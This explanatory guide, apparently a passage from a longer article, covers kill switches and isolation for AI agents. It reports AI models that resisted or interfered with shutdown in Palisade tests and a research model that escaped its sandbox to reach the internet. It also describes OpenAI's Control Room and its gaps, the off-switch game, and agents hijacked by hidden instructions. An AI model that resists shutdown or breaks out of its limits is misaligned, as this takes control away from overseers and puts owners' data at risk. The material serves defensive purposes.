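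The owner also has to be able to log in to the provider's website, so the login codes shouldn't go to the inbox the agent reads. It is worth deleting a spare key during the shutdown drill to see how long the agent keeps working, because a provider may take a little while to apply the change everywhere.

Providers can stop a model on a far larger scale. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused its most capable models in its research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one. The company says the wider work on securing its research environments involved "great cost and delays". A company has reason to hesitate before making such a broad stop because it is expensive. Stopping one job costs much less, even when the alarm turns out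 to be false.

### OpenAI's September incident

In September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes. According to NDTV, a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the training run didn't stop automatically as it should have. OpenAI says this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

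By these figures, the run continued for about 165 minutes after the breach, although the company noticed the problem within the first 15. An automatic stop within a minute of the alert would have cut that time by about 90%. The household could face a similar delay if two people both see the agent misbehave and each assumes the other is dealing with it.

OpenAI then paused some training, testing and other use of its most capable models where tools were involved. It was the second pause in three months. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

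### How Control Room works

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that tracks the jobs using its models for research and can stop any of them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The system connects three parts. The workload is the job itself, such as a training experiment or a test, and researchers write its code. The inference engine is the software and hardware that run the model and return its output. The Control Room service decides whether each job may continue. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) follows one job through the system:

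1. A researcher starts a job. Its code registers with Control Room and asks for a job ID, which ties the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns the ID.
3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, its code sends a request to an inference engine and attaches the ID.
4. Before answering, the engine asks Control Room whether the job still has permission. If it does, the model generates a response.
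5. A person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to stop the job, and Control Room marks the ID as stopped.
6. The job's code is still running and sends its next request. The engine checks the ID again, Control Room denies permission, and the engine refuses.

After the stop instruction, the workload doesn't have to cooperate. It can keep sending requests, but it won't get a response. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check at the engine because research code is spread across many teams and changes constantly, which makes it a poor place for a critical safeguard. The inference layer has far fewer routes through it, and they are all alike. A check there covers every request that passes through that layer.

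A single job may use several models and engines. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that one stop applies to all the models and engines under the same ID. This should help with groups of agents if they belong to the same job or somebody knows which other jobs to stop.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a store of recent answers. The engines handle too many requests to check each one with the central service, so they presumably reuse a recent "yes" for a short time. If Control Room stops a job just after an engine stores a "yes", the job can continue until that answer expires. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Many online services accept a similar delay with access tokens, which can keep working for a while after the owner cancels them.

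At the two actions a second in the last section's example, 35 seconds would allow 70 more actions. Those 35 seconds are counted only from when the instruction reaches Control Room. In September, the monitor raised the alarm long before anyone stopped the run, so a faster switch would have helped only if the alarm had triggered it automatically or the reviewer had known to use it. According to The Insider, a second model now monitors the training of all OpenAI's most capable models and can give the stop instruction itself. This removes the human delay, but only if the monitor recognises the problem.

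### If Control Room itself fails

Control Room is designed to fail closed. If a fault or an attack takes the service down, the engines refuse all requests until it is back. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* describes this as a mechanism that lets the system keep functioning when Control Room is down, which is the opposite of what OpenAI writes. An attacker who disables the service can halt OpenAI's research but can't use the outage to keep a stopped job going.

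The Insider reports that this mode was already active for research on the most capable models at the time of the announcement, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system. This check matters because the system can't refuse an engine that never requests permission.

Control Room leaves the workload's own code running. If a model has written a program that copies files and the job has started it, refusing further output from the model doesn't end the program. OpenAI would still need to stop the job's computers or cut their connections, just as the household needs a power switch as well as a way to delete its model key.

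Control Room covers OpenAI's research and doesn't give customers a switch for their own agents. Raj reports that the company already has separate systems for taking down its public models. CIOL points out that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results for Control Room, a count of the jobs it has stopped or figures on false alarms. The design addresses the September failure, but the 35-second figure comes from the company itself.

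The household can build something similar with a credential proxy that holds the model key. The proxy would run on the router or another small computer, and the firewall would block every other route to a model. If the owner turns the proxy off or it crashes, the agent stops getting decisions from the model.

### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

In early November, the security company CrowdStrike added an "AI Kill Switch" to Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring AI agents in companies. According to the company's press release, the switch can end a running agent, prevent it from starting again on chosen computers, cut off its access to the company network, and record who did what. An authorised administrator has to trigger the switch.

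The release says the switch is "available today", but not all of it was ready at launch. CrowdStrike stops the agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", according to the release. The gateway is a central point through which a company can route its traffic to AI models, and an endpoint is an individual computer. CrowdStrike's product page claims less than the release. It lists cutting off access to chosen models and providers at the gateway as a feature, and blocking by type of agent as "coming soon". EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) says that controls on computers, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers are still in development. CrowdStrike (2026) itself calls the control over model access a foundation for coordinated containment of agents.

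At launch, CrowdStrike's switch also stops the agent at the model, but it works in a different place from Control Room and is less precise.

| | Deleting a model key at home | Control Room | CrowdStrike's switch at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | The provider's check of the key | The inference engine's check of the job ID | The company's gateway |
| Smallest thing it can stop | Everything that uses one key | One job | Access to a chosen model or provider |
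| Who can use it | The account holder | A person or a monitoring system | An authorised administrator |
| What keeps running | Programs on the agent's computer | The workload's own code | Programs on the agent's computer |
| What it would miss | An agent with another key or a local model | A model run outside the system | An agent that reaches its model without the gateway |

If a company's administrator blocks a provider because one agent is misbehaving, every other agent that uses that provider through the gateway also stops, possibly including the one answering customers. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists competing products that are meant to be more selective. Straiker's product can suspend single agents or withdraw their access to particular tools and data. Trust3 AI's can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below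 a set threshold, which saves time at night but depends on how good the score is.

None of these products is for a family with one inbox agent. A small office that already routes its AI traffic through a gateway could use one of them, but should first check whether any employee's agent connects to a model directly.

### The off-switch game

A power switch is less useful if the agent has a reason to prevent people from using it. An agent whose goal is to finish a task can have such a reason without fearing death, because being switched off would get in the way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses a small mathematical model to examine when an agent would do better by leaving its switch alone.

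In the game, an agent considering an action has three choices. It can act without giving the human a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the household's agent has found a folder of old messages and is considering deleting it. There is a 0.6 probability that the owner would be glad to be rid of the folder, which counts as +10, and a 0.4 probability that the owner still needs it, which counts as −20. If the owner always knows which is the case, the choices have these average values:

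| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | Nothing happens | 0 |
| Defer to the owner | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | +6 |

Deferring to the owner is best because the owner permits the deletion when it is useful and prevents it when it is harmful. An agent that wants what the owner wants, but isn't sure what that is, gains from a working off switch because the owner's decision gives it information it lacks.

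Real owners make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever case it is, the useful deletion goes ahead only with probability 1 − *e*, and the harmful one goes ahead with probability *e*:

value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

Deferring is worth more than zero only when *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43. It is worth 4.6 if the owner is wrong one time in ten, but −1 if the owner is wrong half the time, in which case the agent would do better to switch itself off.

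The agent's confidence also affects whether deferring is worthwhile. If it puts the probability that the deletion is welcome at 0.95, it calculates that deleting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. Deferring is now better only if the owner is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time. An agent that is completely certain gains nothing by asking.

People who click "yes" to everything make a different kind of mistake. Anthropic's paid testers let 86.4% of dangerous commands through. If the owner were equally careless and also approved every useful deletion, deferring would be worth 6 − 8 × 0.864, or about −0.9. This is only slightly better than deleting without asking, so the game's argument for deferring depends on the owner reading the request.

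### What the game assumes

In the game, the agent's only goal is to benefit its owner, so it places no value on staying on for its own sake. It treats the owner's decision as evidence about what the owner wants. The game also assumes that the owner is always awake, that questions never annoy them, and that the switch always works. An ordinary inbox agent meets few of these conditions, and nobody has built its model to work out before each step whether to ask the owner.

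The main published objection concerns the agent's beliefs. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that the incentive to obey can disappear if the programmers make a mistake in describing what humans might want. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the game, in which an agent learns a person's goals while helping with them.)

For example, suppose the true probability that deleting the folder is welcome is 0.6, but a programming error makes the agent calculate with 0.95, and the owner is wrong 20% of the time. The agent calculates that deleting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring to the owner is worth 7.4, but the true values are −2 and 3.2. It therefore deletes the folder without deferring to the owner, who could have corrected the error.

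I find this objection a convincing reason not to rely on the agent's incentives alone. The off switch is mainly for cases where somebody has made a mistake, and that mistake could be in the agent's picture of what people want. Carey recommends looking for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part works correctly, and a power cable requires even weaker assumptions than that.

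In May 2025, the research firm Palisade ran tests in which some OpenAI models interfered with a mechanism meant to shut them down, as Windows Central reported in *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row*. Those models are now old, and we can't tell from the tests how often a current agent would do this in somebody's home. But the tests are a good reason to put the switch where the agent can't change it, because it will then work whatever the reason for the interference. At home, the router, the model provider's website and the power cable meet that condition, as long as the agent has no password for the first two.

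A large data centre can't rely on somebody finding the right cable to unplug. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in September 2025 that its kill switches should be built into the hardware. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* quotes him as saying that today's safety software "assumes that you can pull the plug". He wanted to make sure that pulling the plug stays possible, though he didn't claim that it had already become impossible.

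### What the law demands

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. IT Brew notes that the bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button", but both bills are still proposals and have no legal force unless Congress passes them.

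IT Brew also reports that a shutdown could disrupt important services that depend on the model, and that it is unclear whether the software's vendor or the customer's head of IT should make the decision. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, thinks a universal switch is nearly impossible and compares it to shutting down the internet worldwide. The House bill is narrower and would require each developer to be able to halt its own systems. That is feasible for a hosted model but much harder for one whose weights people have already downloaded, because the developer has no connection to the computers that run it.

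The European Union has passed a stop requirement for some AI systems, but it doesn't apply yet. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a "high-risk" system, such as one used to select job applicants, must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

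An agent that sorts a family's mail is unlikely to count as high-risk. If a small office in the EU used the same agent to rank job applications, the agent probably would count as high-risk, and from December 2027 the person overseeing it would need a working way to stop it.

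## Separate computer or virtual machine: a comparison by risk

A stop mechanism limits how long a misbehaving agent keeps going. What it can damage in that time depends on where it runs and which accounts it holds. The household can choose between four arrangements:

1. The agent runs on the laptop, in the owner's account.
2. The agent runs in a VM on the laptop, and the owner shares one folder of copied documents with it.
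3. The agent runs on the spare mini-computer, which the owner has signed in to the usual accounts. Documents and passwords sync, and both machines have a remote-desktop program.
4. The agent runs on the mini-computer with accounts of its own, and the router lets it connect only to the services on its allowlist.

In the last arrangement, the agent sees only the newsletters and school notices that the owner forwards to it. In the other three, it has an access token for the whole mailbox.

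### Four failures in four arrangements

| | Owner's account on the laptop | VM on the laptop | Mini-computer, owner's accounts | Mini-computer, own accounts, filtered network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a mistake and deletes too much | All mail, photos and tax documents | All mail and the shared folder | All mail and the synced files, including the laptop's copies | Forwarded mail and copied documents |
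| Hidden instructions get it to send data to a stranger | Mail and any file the owner can open | Mail and the shared folder | Mail, synced files and saved passwords | Forwarded mail and copied documents |
| A malicious add-on takes over | The owner's whole account on the laptop, then other devices at home | The VM and other devices at home; the laptop only through a flaw in the VM software | The mini-computer and other devices at home; the laptop through remote desktop | The mini-computer; other devices only through a flaw in the router or a permitted service |
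| The agent works around a limit | Uses the browser that is logged in as the owner | Uses the mailbox, for example to reset a password | Uses a synced password or the remote desktop | Finds few other accounts to use |
| Quickest reliable stop | Disconnect the laptop, then shut it down | Pause the VM | Pull the network and power cables | Pull the network and power cables |
| Clean-up after a hijacking | Reinstall the laptop and change every password used on it | Restore a clean VM and cancel the mailbox token | Erase the mini-computer, change every synced password and check the laptop | Erase the mini-computer and cancel the agent's own credentials |

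The VM does better in most rows than the mini-computer that uses the owner's accounts, even though the VM shares the disk and processor of the laptop that holds the tax documents. Syncing and remote desktop give a hijacked agent on the mini-computer easy routes to the laptop's data. An agent in the VM can reach only the shared folder, unless it can break out of the VM.

The add-on row includes other devices because few people restrict what a program can contact on their home network. Red Hat (2026), which sells a platform for running containers, points out that OpenClaw on a laptop inherits the user's network access and can reach every service on the local network. A VM with ordinary settings usually can too, unless a firewall rule on the laptop blocks it.

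Most of the improvement in the last column comes from the accounts and the network filter. If the owner gave a VM the same forwarded mail and copied documents and an equally strict firewall, its column would look almost the same. The main remaining difference would be in the add-on row, where an attacker in the VM would need a flaw in the VM software, while an attacker on the mini-computer would need a way across the network.

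The owner's accounts can easily end up on the mini-computer by accident. OpenClaw's *FAQ* explains how to move an existing agent to a new machine by copying two folders, which preserves its logins, conversations and memory. If a household moves its agent off the laptop this way, it also transfers the old mailbox token and any harmful note already in the agent's memory. Setting up the agent afresh takes longer but leaves both behind.

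A VM can also give an agent access to the owner's accounts. In OpenClaw's instructions for a macOS VM, the user skips the Apple account at first and signs in later if they want iMessage. If the owner signs in with the family's usual account, the agent may get access to private messages that it could not have read from the laptop's disk.

### Why the published rankings differ

The cloud-software maker SkyPilot says there is a clear consensus among security researchers that people should isolate OpenClaw from their personal data, in a container, a VM or a separate machine. Advice differs on which is best, mostly because the sources address different risks.

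Microsoft accepts either a VM or a separate device. It divides the security boundary into identity (the tokens the agent uses), execution (the tools it can run) and persistence (the ways a change can outlast a session). Both options keep harmful code off the owner's everyday system, and the owner can wipe either one, but neither restricts the agent's tokens. Microsoft assumes that an agent that browses the web and installs extensions will eventually process something malicious, so it puts containment and recovery ahead of prevention. By that standard, the two options are roughly equal, though a VM is quicker to restore.

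TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* rates isolation as "Medium" on a Mac mini or Raspberry Pi, "High" on a VM or Docker container, and "Very high" on a rented server. The risk it lists for the spare device is that the agent "runs on a real machine with real credentials"; for the VM, it is escape. But an owner can put real credentials in a VM just as easily, and the guide tells readers never to connect their primary accounts. Following that advice removes most of the reason for the spare device's lower rating. The rented server, usually a VM itself, gets the top rating for its network isolation, although the guide warns that a wrong setting can expose it to the public internet.

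OpenClaw's documentation puts a rented server first and a macOS VM last, based on cost, uptime and whether websites accept the agent's IP address. It says a VM suits people who want strict isolation, but it is comparing the VM with running the agent directly on their everyday Mac, so this doesn't imply that a VM is safer than a second computer.

OpenClaw's guidance for an agent shared by colleagues allows a dedicated machine, a VM or a container. It is stricter about accounts, and says the agent should have its own browser profile and stay signed out of personal Apple and Google accounts, because mixing personal and company identities removes the separation.

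Anderson (2026), in *Using OpenClaw Without Getting Hacked*, written for the security company DefectDojo, recommends a VM or a physically separate machine on a guest network. He considers Docker insufficient because programs have broken out of containers. TechRadar disagrees about Docker's strength and rates it the same as a VM. Anthropic's documentation for its own sandbox software falls between the two. It describes a shared kernel as acceptable for some threats and recommends a separate VM or gVisor, a program that handles most of a container's kernel requests itself, for stronger isolation.

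| Source | Order | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | VM and separate device equal | A hijacked agent damages its host or leaves something behind |
| TechRadar | Rented server, then VM and container, then spare device | Varies: credentials on the device, escape from the VM, wrong settings elsewhere |
| OpenClaw | Rented server, dedicated hardware, a combination, then a macOS VM for special needs | The agent goes offline, costs too much or gets blocked by websites |
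| Anderson | VM and separate machine equal, container insufficient | The agent breaks out through the shared kernel |

None of this shows whether a separate computer or a virtual machine is the stronger barrier once the agent has its own accounts in either place. Many people would assume two computers must be safer than one.

### The case against separate machines

Rutkowska (2014), in *Software compartmentalization vs. physical separation*, disputes that assumption. She founded Qubes OS, an operating system that divides one computer into many VMs, so she was also defending her own design. Her argument has five premises:

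1. Two computers are useful together only if data can pass between them, so they need a network connection, USB drives or at least discs.
2. The software that handles these connections is large and contains flaws. An attacker on one machine can go after the other's Wi-Fi driver, network settings or USB handling, so a separate machine is only as secure as that software.
3. Parts of a single computer can exchange data through much simpler connections. Qubes confines the network hardware to one VM and can do the same with USB. The other VMs exchange data with these through shared memory and don't need a Wi-Fi driver.
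4. The hypervisor and the processor's protections are harder to attack than the network and USB software.
5. VMs are cheap, so one person can have many, each for a narrow purpose. A separate machine is expensive, and its owner will probably use it for other things too.

She concludes that VMs on one computer can protect some kinds of work better than two computers would. *Template:Software compartmentalization vs. physical separation*, a wiki page from the privacy-focused system Whonix, summarises this cautiously, saying physical isolation "might be less secure" for specific desktop tasks.

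One of her examples is her own email. Her mail program runs in one VM and her encryption keys are in another. Links from messages open in a third, and she can open a suspicious attachment in a disposable VM. Doing this with physical machines would take several computers. Her mail VM can connect only to her mail server, but she warns that this rule is mainly for catching mistakes, and she considers it mostly impractical to prevent deliberate leaks.

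The first two premises apply to the household, because the laptop fetches finished documents from the mini-computer. But the laptop's network software is already exposed to every phone and television on the home Wi-Fi. Moving the agent to the mini-computer adds one more possible attacker on that network, while running it in a VM adds a new target, the VM software. A router rule can also drop the mini-computer's traffic before it reaches the laptop, a filter that Rutkowska's two-computer example lacks.

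The third premise depends on Qubes. A typical VM program on Windows or macOS leaves the Wi-Fi driver, the USB software and the owner's browser together in the laptop's main operating system. Anyone who takes over that system also controls the VM. Such a program therefore lacks the small, separate connections on which Rutkowska bases her case.

Later discoveries have weakened her fourth premise more than the others. She judged attacks on the processor's protections extremely difficult and attacks on the hypervisor very difficult, and thought extra software such as emulated devices was the easiest target. She relied on experience because she knew of no meaningful way to measure the difficulty. In 2014 she wrote that nobody had publicly shown an attack on the processor's memory protection or on Intel's main virtualisation feature. In 2018, researchers published Meltdown, which let ordinary programs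 read the kernel's memory on many Intel processors. A variant of Foreshadow, another flaw published that year, could let a VM read data belonging to the hypervisor or to other VMs. Manufacturers have since released fixes.

Such flaws are the best argument for separate hardware, because an agent on the mini-computer can't use them to read the laptop's memory.

Rutkowska also notes that two VMs an attacker already controls can signal to each other, for example through the timing of the processor's cache, often at only a few bits per second. She considers this mostly irrelevant to ordinary use. A much worse case is a hijacked VM that can work out another VM's private key by observing such effects. This is harder on a desktop, where the owner may use the key only a few times a day, than on a server that an attacker can ask to use it repeatedly. She adds that separate machines don't rule out such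 attacks either, citing research on recovering keys from the sound a computer makes.

There have been few direct replies. In *Attempts to solve security problems with dualism are usually wrong* (2015), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, one commenter objected that Qubes moves trust from the operating system to the processor, which outsiders can't inspect as easily. The commenter still expected a net benefit, because processor makers test their products better than most software companies do. Invisible Things Lab's *Resources* lists later papers by Rutkowska, including *Intel x86 considered harmful* (2015), which criticizes the hardware Qubes relies on, and *Qubes Air* (2018), which extends the design to compartments on separate devices. She therefore came to treat the two approaches as compatible.

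For a household, the fifth premise is the most useful. With VMs, one agent can read the mail while another edits tax documents without a network connection, and the owner doesn't have to buy a second machine. The warning about reuse also applies to the mini-computer. If the family later turns it into a backup server, the agent will share a computer with the photos again.

### How much does separate hardware add?

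A simple formula shows when the choice between a VM and a separate computer matters. All the inputs here are invented, because nobody has published reliable rates for home agents. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the agent turns hostile during a year
- *q* be the chance that a hostile agent crosses to the laptop
- *s* be the chance that credentials it shares with the owner expose the same data anyway

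"Hostile" covers hijacked agents and agents that work around limits by themselves.

The data stays safe only if the agent fails to cross and the credentials don't expose it. If these events are independent, the chance that both hold is (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*), which gives:

yearly chance of loss = *p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)]

Suppose *p* is 0.1, and moving from a VM to separate hardware lowers *q* from 0.02 to 0.005.

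| Credentials | VM | Separate hardware | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the owner (*s* = 0.3) | 3.14% | 3.04% | 3% |
| The agent's own, narrowly limited (*s* = 0.02) | 0.40% | 0.25% | 37% |

With shared credentials, a second computer hardly helps, because most data leaks don't require access to the laptop. Keeping the VM and narrowing the credentials cuts the risk from 3.14% to 0.40%. That reduction is about 26 times as large as the one from buying a second computer and keeping the shared credentials. Separate hardware is a worthwhile next step once the credentials are narrow.

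The independence assumption is doubtful because a skilled attacker is better at both breaking out and exploiting credentials. Suppose half of all hostile episodes are too crude to succeed by either route. In the other half, the chance of crossing to the laptop is 4% from a VM and 1% from separate hardware, and the chance that shared credentials expose the data is 60%. The averages are the same as before, but the yearly risk is now 3.08% with a VM and 3.02% with separate hardware. Separate hardware now reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points instead of 0.10, because more of the attackers who could cross to the laptop could also get the data through the credentials.

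Credentials can also help the agent reach the laptop. If the mini-computer holds a synced password for the laptop's remote desktop, *q* might be 0.05 instead of 0.005. With *s* at 0.3, the yearly risk would then be 3.35%, higher than with the VM.

The formula also assumes that *p* is the same everywhere. An agent on an always-on mini-computer may read more messages than one that stops whenever the laptop sleeps, so it has more chances to encounter an attack. A rise in *p* from 10% to 10.4% would cancel the benefit of the hardware if credentials are shared, while with narrow credentials *p* would have to rise to almost 16%.

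The formula leaves out mistakes by an agent that isn't hostile, such as deleting the wrong mail. It also assigns the same loss to a leaked school notice and a leaked tax return.

### Which arrangement suits whom

The formula can also roughly estimate when hardware is worth its price. A new $899 Mac mini that lasts four years costs about $225 a year. With narrow credentials, the invented figures imply that it lowers the yearly chance of a loss by about 0.15 percentage points compared with a VM, so it would pay for itself through security alone only if a loss cost the household around $150,000. A spare mini-computer that uses $26 of electricity a year would pay for itself if a loss cost about $18,000. Different inputs would change both figures, but using a computer the household already owns is much easier to justify than buying one.

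Running the agent in the owner's account takes the least effort, but it suits almost nobody with a logged-in bank session and private files. The low effort may be reason enough to try an agent this way on an old laptop that holds nothing important, though such a laptop is already in effect a separate machine.

A VM suits people who use an agent while they are at the laptop, or who want to try one for a month before deciding on hardware. A macOS VM requires no new hardware, and OpenClaw estimates that it needs about 20 minutes of setup and 60 GB of free disk space. The main inconvenience is that closing a Mac laptop's lid puts it to sleep and stops the agent, unless the owner has connected power, an external display, a keyboard and a mouse. This hardly affects short tasks done at the laptop, such as sorting the morning's mail, but it prevents the agent from working overnight with the lid closed.

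The mini-computer signed in to the owner's accounts is hard to recommend. It keeps the agent online and is easy to unplug, but it exposes most of the data that using a second computer was supposed to protect. Someone who needs an agent to work on personal websites around the clock might accept this exposure, but should still turn off password syncing, remove the remote-desktop route to the laptop and keep the bank login off the machine.

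The mini-computer with its own accounts and a filtered network suits a household that wants an always-on agent and has a spare machine. It also suits people who install many add-ons, since a malicious one would run on a computer with little worth stealing. The hardware can be modest if the model is hosted. OpenClaw's minimum for a Raspberry Pi is 1 GB of memory and 500 MB of free disk space. The work is a greater burden than the hardware, because the owner has to set up the forwarding, maintain the allowlist and copy documents back and forth.

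Anderson claims that isolated agents can provide 80% of the value "with 0% of the risk to your critical systems". Zero risk is too optimistic, since both VMs and networks can have flaws, and how much value remains depends on the task. His examples of summarising public documents, writing code that a person reviews, and preparing for meetings from public profiles work well without private accounts. Sorting a household's real inbox needs a private account, so a family that mainly wants this would lose much more than 20% of the value. That family would be better off with a VM and a token limited to reading and drafting than with a second computer and full access.

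A small office with client files has more to lose, so a separate machine with its own accounts is probably worth buying if the office has no suitable spare. The office could also run the agent in a VM on that machine. It could then quickly restore a clean copy, and an attacker who escaped from the VM would still have to cross the network to reach the client files. Adding the VM takes more memory and maintenance, so it makes sense mainly if someone already looks after the office's computers.

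For people whose data could endanger someone if it leaked, such as journalists with confidential sources, even the lowest risk in the table may be too high. They should keep that data off any machine or account the agent can reach. Microsoft suggests that it may be right not to deploy OpenClaw at all in most environments.
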